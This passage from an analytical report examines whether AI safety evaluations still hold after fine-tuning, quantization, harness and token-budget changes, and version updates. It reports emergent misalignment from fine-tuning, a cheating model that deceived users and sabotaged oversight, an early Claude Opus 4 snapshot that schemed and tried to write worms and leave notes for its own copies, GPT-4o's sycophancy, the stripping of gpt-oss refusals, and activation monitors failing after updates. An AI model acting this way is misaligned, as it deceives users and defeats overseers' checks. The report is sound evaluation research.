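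Reading through the fine-tuning data may not help much either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the insecure-code data, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Training a model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned, even though a human reviewer would have seen nothing wrong with them.

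### Avoiding the damage or undoing it

Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training on insecure code and tested each one. The models usually learned the task first and became misaligned later. Stopping at the last checkpoint without a significant loss of alignment preserved 93% of the new skill on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven affected runs. This failed with the medical data, because alignment on their prompts fell early and no checkpoint had both alignment and 90% of the skill.

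Customers of a closed service often can't get the intermediate checkpoints. For GPT-4o, the pair instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment is avoidable. This holds in many of their cases, but knowing when to stop training requires testing the checkpoints for alignment and choosing the right test. Alignment or truthfulness got worse in 15 cases, but both got worse in only five of them.

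Researchers with access to a model's weights can also block selected internal directions during training. Casademunt and colleagues did this, and *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* credits the method with a roughly tenfold reduction in one open model and a sixfold reduction in another.

Reversing the effect can take surprisingly little training. Wang and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o version they had fine-tuned on insecure code, using 35 steps with four examples of secure code in each. Misalignment on their main test fell to 0.1%. With correct health advice instead of secure code, it fell to 0.5% after the same number of steps. On a broader set of tests, though, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

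The same team mixed good and bad examples in varying proportions to see how much bad data causes misalignment. Misalignment appeared in their test once 25% of the examples were wrong for health advice, and 75% for code. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the test's misalignment score was still zero. In another experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often than before. A repeat test can therefore miss a real change, which is a practical version of the problem that Bakman and colleagues' theorem describes in principle.

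### When safety moves and ability doesn't

Costa and Vicente also gave their models questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. None of the four model families lost a statistically detectable amount of accuracy after insecure-code training, though the sample had only 228 questions and GPT-4o and Qwen3 may have lost about 2 points. By contrast, GPT-4.1 had dropped 51 points on alignment. A customer who reruns only capability benchmarks after fine-tuning could easily miss a drop in alignment that large.

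Even harmless training made the models' answers less consistent. Costa and Vicente had the models play 100 characters and fill in a questionnaire about morals ten times. Their measure of repeatability fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, and by 60% after training on secure code. After training on secure code, the answers mostly moved by a single point on the scale. A tester who asks each question once may therefore get a less dependable answer from the fine-tuned model than from the original, and would need more samples to make the same claim.

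Changes in a model's ability can also distort its safety score. Qi and colleagues found that training for longer on Alpaca didn't necessarily produce more harmful replies, and thought this was probably because the model had become worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. A model that tries to explain how to make a weapon but fails would look safer on such a test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) calls for safety measurements that take capability into account.

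### Fine-tuning towards the worst case before release

A developer can also make the worst change it can think of and test the result before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. OpenAI had a strong reason to do this because it can't take the weights back once people have downloaded them. Wallace and colleagues say the earlier practice of reporting how often the released version refuses had a key flaw, because attackers don't have to use that version.

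OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who can collect specialist data but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Playing this attacker, OpenAI first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% with little loss of ability. It then trained separate versions for biology and hacking, with the same reinforcement learning system it uses for its own reasoning models. It didn't train a version for AI self-improvement, the third danger its policy tracks, because it judged that gpt-oss was nowhere near the threshold and that a little more training was unlikely to change that.

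The closed model o3 served as a reference for ability below the "High" threshold. The other comparison models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, are open, so their results indicated the level of ability an attacker could already get by downloading a model.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on the other internal tests. On free-response questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score measured its refusals rather than its knowledge. The retrained model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20% on the same questions, but it did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average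 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

Fine-tuning barely changed gpt-oss's hacking results. OpenAI trained the model on 264 security puzzles and held out the professional-level ones for the final test, where the improvement was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too early, and gpt-oss had already had a lot of training in those general skills. Repeated attempts would have helped somewhat, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

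OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

This result can be treated as an estimate of the worst case but not as an upper limit, because the specialist training sets were fairly small, the harness was basic, and an attacker could add back some of the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI did not retrain the other open models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with them and makes gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous than it was. The experiments also used a near-final checkpoint, not the one OpenAI released. Wallace and colleagues say that its capabilities were similar to the final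 model's. Even this study therefore assumes, probably safely but without testing, that results carry over from one version to another.

### Whether dangerous-capability tests should include fine-tuning

Some people have argued for years that developers should routinely do the same with closed models. A former OpenAI employee makes this case in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post that appears to date from around 2025. It says companies mostly test general-purpose versions and don't test the versions somebody could make by training for one dangerous task, such as designing bioweapons. Of the leading companies, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and the author found limited evidence that it was doing so. The gpt-oss study is a clear example of this testing, but on a model whose weights OpenAI was about to release.

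One commenter on the post, who worked on early dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalls warning that the tests would be "worse than useless" if they never included fine-tuning. His colleagues agreed that fine-tuning would be added eventually and said weaker elicitation was enough for the time being. Almost three years later, he was surprised that fine-tuning still wasn't the norm.

Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist on release day, because people keep building better harnesses and fine-tunes. That's true, and it limits what any test before release can show, but it doesn't justify ignoring versions that do exist. The author replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

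The best reason for developers not to fine-tune and retest a model may be that fine-tuning adds little to one that is already extensively trained. The gpt-oss results support this for hacking and partly for biology, where Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. A developer could get much of the benefit by testing a version that doesn't refuse and has good tools, which is much cheaper than a full attack simulation. But OpenAI learned how little the specialist training added only by doing it, on one model in 2025, and the result could be different for a model with more biology knowledge to bring out. It seems sensible to repeat the full exercise occasionally, especially when a model scores just under a threshold.

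The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so customers can fine-tune it only through the developer's service, where the developer can inspect the data and test the resulting model. This makes the worst case less severe, as long as the inspection works. In 2023, OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing, and the company may well have fixed the problem since.

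### How often customers' fine-tuning does harm

The percentages above come from tests on data that researchers picked to find out whether an effect exists, so they don't measure the chance that a customer's fine-tuned model will turn out unsafe. Llama's rate, which rises to 16.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, is the share of its replies to deliberately harmful instructions that were judged harmful. The 2 open models in 12 that became consistently misaligned did so after training on one bad dataset, which hardly any customer would choose. The experiments show that a safety result can fail to carry over even when nobody intends harm. Estimating how often this happens to customers would require knowing what they train on, with what settings, and what their users then ask.

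*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) audited models that people had published on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The researchers read descriptions of small models, chose a varied selection and kept two families for testing, one of nine models and one of five. They deliberately included some whose makers had trained them on harmful data or stripped them of refusals, and they say the sample is not random. It can show what sorts of models are available to download, but a failure rate among these 14 would be a very poor guide to the rest of the site or to the private models that companies train on their own records.

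The companies that sell fine-tuning are in a much better position to find out because they hold the original model and every customer's version of it. They could run the same safety test on the original and a random sample of the customers' versions, then publish the differences without revealing anyone's data.

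## Experiments that change compression, tools or settings

Compressing a model, connecting a tool or raising a token limit doesn't train the model on anything new, and the product usually keeps its name. Whether an old evaluation result stays valid after such a change depends partly on whether it measured the model's ability, its refusals or a separate monitor.

### What compression does to ability and refusals

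Most models that run on phones and laptops are 4-bit copies, in which each weight can take only sixteen values. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that such a copy is about a quarter of the original's size and nearly as capable, and that people usually check only its capability.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a check of writing quality can stand in for a safety test after compression, using six open models of up to about 7 billion weights. Nine compressed copies scored no more than 2 points below the original on quality, enough to pass the check, but refused harmful requests at least 10 points less often. In the worst case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights scored 8 points higher on quality after compression but refused 68 points less often. Seven of the nine were among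 the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample data to choose the rounded values. The formats of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, did better. With 4 or more bits per weight, they changed refusals by less than 3 points, as counted by a judge model, though Kadadekar still rejected one of the six 4-bit copies.

Compression also sometimes ruins a model's abilities. AWQ and GPTQ both badly damaged the writing of Kadadekar's smaller Qwen model, and Kaya discarded a GPTQ copy of another Qwen model because it no longer worked. A quality check would catch these failures, but smaller changes are easier to miss. Kaya cites work by Dutta and colleagues in which quantized models' individual answers changed while their overall accuracy stayed flat.

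Kaya's own study covers three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and its main tests were fixed in advance. Kaya compared each 4-bit copy with the original and with an 8-bit copy, which should behave almost identically to the original. Even the 8-bit copies were labeled differently from the originals, as harmful or harmless, on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes went both ways and the overall rates barely moved. A tester who counts changed labels will therefore overestimate the effect of compression.

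At 4 bits, two of the three models did change, in opposite directions. When Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply for Qwen2.5-3B, a judge model found harmful content in 24.2% of its replies, up from 18.0%. Kaya's own labels gave a larger rise of about 19 points, with a wide margin of error. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the drop is not clearly an improvement.

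To find the cause, Kaya made more copies of the model, changing the weights by as much as 4-bit compression had, but in a random pattern. On average, these copies behaved like the original. When Kaya scaled the real rounding error up or down, the effect grew or shrank roughly in proportion. So the direction of the change depends on the particular rounding error, and two compressed copies of one model can behave differently. This may be why Kaya and Kadadekar got different results with AWQ. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of a Llama model with 3 billion weights lost 23 points on refusals, while Kaya's AWQ copy complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original. However, they also used different prompts.

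General quality checks can miss all of these changes. With half the real rounding error, Llama assigned almost the same probability to ordinary harmless replies, but it complied with jailbreaks 5.8 percentage points less often. Kaya recommends using 8-bit copies where there is enough memory, and otherwise comparing every copy with its original. A customer can't make that comparison if the host compresses the model without telling them. Both studies used small models, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

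### Monitors that stay the same while the model changes

Some developers add an activation monitor, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to flag things like harmful requests. It takes less compute than having a second model check the text. But it depends on how one version of the model represents information, so an update can break it even if the model's answers are as good as before.

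Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes, a very simple kind of classifier, on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. There were four monitors, for harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests mixed with safe ones that resemble them (the "refusal" monitor). Duan froze the probes, updated the models and tested the probes again. The updates were:

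- five methods of quantization
- three LoRA adapters, for following instructions, refusing harmful requests and removing personal information
- the same three adapters merged into the weights
- one safety adapter trained on an already quantized model, a method known as QLoRA.

Duan measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop and an AUC below 0.70 as unusable. Each of the 2,520 cells covers one probe at one layer of one model after one update.

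| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Separate and merged adapters caused the same damage, so the cause is the change to the weights, not how the adapter runs. QLoRA looks worst, but its only adapter was for safety, while the LoRA rows average over adapters for three purposes, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

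Results varied even more between monitors than between adapters. Large drops occurred in 57.1% of cells for the personal-information monitor, 35.9% for harmful prompts, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for refusal. A third of all cells test quantization, which caused almost no large drops, so the personal-information monitor's rate after adapters alone must be at least 82%. One of the adapters retrained the model on personal information, which probably explains part of that high rate.

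A small fall in AUC can also hide a larger practical loss. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of relevant cases that the high-stakes monitor caught fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points, although its median AUC fell by only 0.014.

The updates mostly preserved the information the probes need. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost performance. The old probes had failed because the updated models represented the same distinction along a different internal direction.

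That makes it possible to repair the old probe without labeling any examples. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a mapping from the new activity back to the old, and fed the mapped activity to the old probe. Of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and all 111 met Duan's standard, which was to regain half the lost AUC or get back above 0.70. That standard is fairly lenient, but the privacy monitor returned almost exactly to its original AUC of about 0.855. Mappings fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse. The method needs the old model, so an operator who deletes it after an update can't use this repair.

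Duan tested only two small models and only linear probes, and built the high-stakes monitor from synthetic templates. The 2,520 cells also come from just 84 combinations of model, monitor and update, each tested at six layers with five versions of the probe, so they are weaker evidence than 2,520 independent results would be. The gap between 2% and 43–54% still seems too wide to be chance, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same difference between quantization and fine-tuning. Some details differ, however. After Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on 256 refusal examples, its probes lost 8.1 points on the prompts that Duan used for the refusal monitor, which was Duan's most stable, and QLoRA did less damage than LoRA. It would be premature to exempt any type of monitor from retesting.

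A working monitor also doesn't show that the model still refuses harmful requests. Quantization barely affected Duan's probes but sharply reduced refusals in some of Kadadekar's models. An operator who compresses a model should therefore test its refusals even if the monitor still works.

### One model in different harnesses

The same GPT-6 Astra model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, in two different harnesses. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long history with a summary.

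| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 to 81 points at equal effort. Reasoning effort greatly affects scores in the Standard harness and hardly affects them in the other, so a tester who used only one harness would misjudge how much effort matters. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the other run.

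OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how such a gap can arise. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every turn. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction, as ChatGPT and Codex already did, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra on unpublished games are consistent with it.

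Readers can easily mistake a change of harness for progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated next to Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On the same harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

Other benchmarks show smaller but substantial gaps between harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4%, 48.1% and 61.7% on biology data in three harnesses, according to *SpatialBench* (2025). *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the same model scored 45.9% and 55.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, in two harnesses.

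Sometimes the harness makes little difference to the score. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three harnesses on 36 AI research tasks with three models. No model's best score out of three attempts differed by more than 0.035 between harnesses, and the ranking of the models never changed. *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports that, on investment banking tasks, the harness had a modest effect on quality and a much larger one on running time.

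Part of the disagreement may come from how well testers connect a harness to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites one harness that scored 19.1% with minimal connecting code and 73.4% with the full version. It also notes that many comparisons rest on single runs, which can't separate the harness's effect from luck. Its own reruns found real effects for particular pairings of model and harness, and a harness that helped one model could hurt another. It also reports that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, so a score without a harness version can go out of date within hours.

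### Larger token budgets

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the token cap on these tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million moved that estimate from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models. The 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation, since AISI said in May that the longest task in the set was 12 hours long. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress over the past year also looks about 60% faster at the higher cap.

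Ordinary users can afford the larger budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of an attempt with the 50-million-token limit at around $10. About 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models in one harness on five other benchmarks, raising each token limit above its usual level.

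| Benchmark | Usual limit → higher limit, in tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 points |
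| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual limits were already generous. On HealthBench, a budget about 600 times larger produced almost no gain. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers and gave credit if any of them was right. In half the runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger answer budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. This feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can see whether an attack worked. Somebody asking a medical question usually can't check the answer as easily, so the scores overstate what that user would get.

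Testing only a modest increase in the token cap can also be misleading. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), doubling the cap from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made almost no difference to one model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, even though the model had hit the cap in about 81% of its failed attempts. AISI found that each doubling adds roughly the same amount to the success rate, and going from 2.5 to 50 million tokens takes more than four doublings, so testing a single doubling can easily miss the effect. But using more tokens doesn't always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score on a test of defensive security work with roughly a tenth of the tokens the DeepSeek runs used.

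### Safety tests inside a harness

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then in three harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers in total. Average safety fell by 0.8 points in ReAct and in a multi-agent harness. It fell by 7.3 points in a map-reduce harness, which splits a question into parts for several copies of the model and then combines their answers.

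That fall is partly an artefact of the test. Splitting the multiple-choice questions usually removed the answer options, so the copies answered as if the questions were open-ended. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between the two formats moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points without any harness. The effect of map-reduce also varied widely between models. On questions that test whether a model flatters its user, it made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

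A harness can affect refusals more directly. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 as agents with tools. Without an explicit step for considering safety and declining, neither model refused any of the harmful tasks; with it, both refused more than 90%. The paper is evaluating its own method, and a harness with no proper way to decline is a weak baseline. Even so, evaluators shouldn't apply a refusal rate measured in ordinary chat to an agent without a new test.

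### Which changes moved which results

Changing the harness or greatly increasing the token budget affected measured ability most, but the effect varies so much between benchmarks that no standard correction to an old score would work. Compression mostly preserved ability in these experiments, but its worst effects were on refusals, the model's own safeguard.

The large drops Duan reported, by contrast, were failures of the monitor and don't show that the updated models behaved worse. An operator who sees fewer alarms after adding an adapter can't tell from that alone whether the model has become safer or the monitor has stopped working. Running the monitor on a labelled set of harmful and harmless prompts would show which.

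## Developers' records of successive versions

Most of the experiments above used models that researchers had picked or altered for the purpose. Developers also change their own products frequently and publish records of some of these changes, such as a new system card, an addendum to an old one, or an account of why they withdrew an update. These records often show which tests a company ran again, which results it carried over, and why. They are messier evidence than experiments because a company usually changes several things at once and chooses what to publish.

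### Testing one checkpoint and releasing another

OpenAI's system card for o1, a reasoning model released on 5 December 2024, is unusually explicit about applying one checkpoint's test results to a later one. OpenAI tested the release for disallowed content and jailbreaks, but it ran the dangerous-capability tests on a near-final checkpoint, which outside red-teamers also used. It judged that the earlier results still applied because the base model was the same and the later post-training was incremental, mainly improving how o1 followed instructions and formats.

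That is a fair argument for tests of knowledge, but a weaker one for tasks that involve tools, because a model can fail those by formatting a command badly, and better formatting would then raise its score. OpenAI didn't publish both checkpoints' scores on the same dangerous-capability tests, so readers can't tell how large the effect was. On 17 December OpenAI released another improved version of o1 to developers and noted that the card did not cover it. By then there were at least three versions of o1, and the dangerous-capability results came from one that customers never received.

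In May 2025, Anthropic had a bad early test result for Claude Opus 4 that it believed no longer applied. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had found that an early snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. The snapshot had tried to write self-propagating worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

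Anthropic published this in the Claude 4 system card and explained why it expected the final model to behave differently. The early snapshot complied too readily with harmful system prompts, partly because Anthropic had accidentally left out a fine-tuning dataset meant to prevent this. Most of Apollo's scenarios also told the model to pursue a goal at all costs, which tends to bring out this compliance. After further training, Anthropic's own tests indicated that the problem was largely fixed. This claim is better supported than the claim that o1's results carried over, because Anthropic identified a cause, changed it and tested the result. But the card doesn't include a repeat of Apollo's tests on the final model, so the worms are documented only for the early snapshot, and there is no measure of how far the scheming fell in the released Claude Opus 4.

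Even when the same outside tester examines both checkpoints, the comparison may be inconclusive. Of the two Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints that AISI tested, the older succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer in 6 of 10. If the two were equally able, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 0.37 under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. That is far above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes to get below it. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 50 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The results don't show that the checkpoints are equal either, since they are compatible with both no change and a doubling of the success rate.

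### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when they were wrong or in distress. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update had looked good in standard offline tests and that people in a small live trial seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.

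The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Its regression tests were accurate about what they measured, but they didn't measure sycophancy, which may even have improved the results of the live trial, since many people enjoy flattery.

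OpenAI later built the sycophancy test it had lacked. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a score of 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model, a fall of 64% on a scale where lower is better. In early trials with real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, so the offline test predicted the real change fairly well. The table doesn't include the withdrawn update, so it can't show whether the test would have prevented its release.

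### The same model with more computing power

GPT-5 also came in a "thinking-pro" setting, which runs the gpt-5-thinking model with extra parallel computation while it answers. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations in this setting because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results "strong proxies". The weights are the same, so this is probably a good assumption for refusals, but it is less safe for ability, given how much a larger token budget improved results in AISI's hacking tests.

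People had already argued about this over o3-pro, which OpenAI released in June 2025 without its own system card. OpenAI referred readers to the o3 card, saying that both products used the same underlying model. Critics objected that OpenAI was selling o3-pro as more capable, so the o3 results might understate what it could do. GPT-5.4 Pro later drew a similar complaint because the GPT-5.4 card didn't cover it. The critics have the better argument on dangerous abilities, because customers were paying extra for what the Pro setting added to the same weights.

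By the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI had qualified the claim. It still generally treated the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for the Pro setting, but it tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed. OpenAI reported results for both versions on two biology tests. GPT-5.5 identified the working protein in 0.4% of problems and GPT-5.5 Pro in 0.0%, against a warning threshold of 30%. When designing DNA sequences, GPT-5.5 beat a standard design program 13.8% of the time and Pro did so 16.5% of the time, against a threshold of 90%. Pro's extra computing made no material difference on these tests, but both tasks were far beyond either version. A task that the model can nearly do would better test whether the ordinary model's results are a good proxy for Pro's.

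### GPT-5.6 in July and August

OpenAI has sometimes documented an update only after people had started using it. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model to respond better to users in distress, but it did not publish its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) until 27 October. The addendum reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. For the 24 days between the update and the addendum, the original system card still described how the previous model responded to these users.

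Two versions can also be in use at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, covered three models, including Sol, the most capable, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. On 6 August OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ordinary ChatGPT conversations but kept the July versions in ChatGPT Work and its coding tool, Codex. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" then referred to two different models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the new versions, distinguishes the July and August versions by month.

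| Subject | What OpenAI did for the August versions | Reason for anything not repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content, jailbreaks, health, factual errors | Tested the new versions | – |
| Biology, "High" threshold | Ran all four tests | – |
| Biology, "Critical" threshold | Ran two of three tests on Sol | The third could not change the overall rating |
| Hacking | Tested near-final checkpoints | No new training designed to improve hacking after those checkpoints |
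| AI self-improvement | Ran no tests | Sol's general abilities were similar to July's |
| Safeguards around the model | Reused those built for the earlier versions | Same risk ratings as in July |

The omitted biology test measures how well a model predicts whether altered viruses will package their genetic material. OpenAI requires a majority of the three tests to exceed their thresholds, and two had already come in below, so its reasoning is sound as far as the rating goes. But the July version had come closest to the threshold on the omitted test, scoring 0.529 against 0.600, and had reached only about a quarter and a sixth of the threshold on the other two. The missing score would therefore have been the most informative about how near the August version is to "Critical".

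OpenAI's reason in the case of hacking is close to the one Heron's developer gave. Training can improve hacking without being "designed to" do so, and better general coding or persistence would probably help with both. The checkpoints were near-final, so any difference from the final model may be small, but OpenAI does not estimate it.

The judgement that the August versions were below "Critical" for hacking rests on their measured abilities being similar to those of the July versions. The card lists only one test for that threshold, which involves finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software, and gives no score for it. It does give scores for a set of hacking puzzles, but Sol solved 97% of them, which leaves almost no room to detect improvement. The results for simulated networks include GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 but not the July version of GPT-5.6.

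Those network results are also too coarse to compare versions closely. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would pass about 56% of the time, so two identical copies of it would get different results on about half of such scenarios. Chance may therefore explain why GPT-5.3 Codex passed a firewall scenario, GPT-5.4 failed it, GPT-5.5 passed it and the August Sol failed it.

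OpenAI used "several intelligence evaluations", which it doesn't name, to infer that Sol remained below the "High" threshold for self-improvement. General scores are a reasonable screen for a model far from the threshold but a poor one for a model close to it, because similar averages can hide a gain in one skill.

Where the August card does give scores for both versions of Sol, they are close:

| Test | July | August |
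|---|---|---|
| Identifying the working protein (threshold 30%) | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| Designing DNA sequences (threshold 90%) | 13.7% | 12.6% |
| Safe replies to the most severe biology requests | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| Safe replies to dual-use biology requests | 91.1% | 94.5% |
| Refusal score for hacking requests taken from real use | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| Refusal score for synthetic hacking requests | 99.8% | 98.2% |

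The DNA test has 550 tasks, so a change of about 1 point could easily be due to chance. These results support the view that the August update was modest, at least in biology and in refusing dangerous requests. They can't confirm the claims about hacking ability or self-improvement.

For most other safety tests, OpenAI compared the August versions with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced in ChatGPT. That comparison is right for ChatGPT users who have just been moved to a new model, but it doesn't show how the July and August versions of Sol differ. The safety tests also ran at the lowest reasoning setting in use. OpenAI says this setting covers the vast majority of usage, but paying users can choose more effort with a slider. Applying the results to higher settings requires a further, unstated assumption that they carry over.

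In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's policy, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI saw no corresponding increase in bad responses during online trials and released the model while it investigated the discrepancy. The test may exaggerate the everyday problem because its simulated users are deliberately adversarial, but live trials can easily miss rare, serious failures.

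### Scores for older models in a new system card

Readers often use the columns for older models in a system card to judge how much a new model has improved. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI warned that values for models still in service, such as o3, come from the latest versions of those models and "may vary slightly" from those published at launch. A column headed "o3" in August 2025 may therefore describe a later version than the one released in April. OpenAI repeated the warning in the August card for GPT-5.6 and added that policies, graders and datasets also change, so scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones.

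The same card shows how much this matters, because it lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant separately. The figures are the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant at launch | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, long conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
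| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 90.6% |

On the first three tests, Sol did better than the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant but worse than the June update. If the card had reported only one of those versions, the choice would have determined whether Sol appeared to have improved or regressed. The two versions differ by about 13 points on self-harm and 22 on gore.

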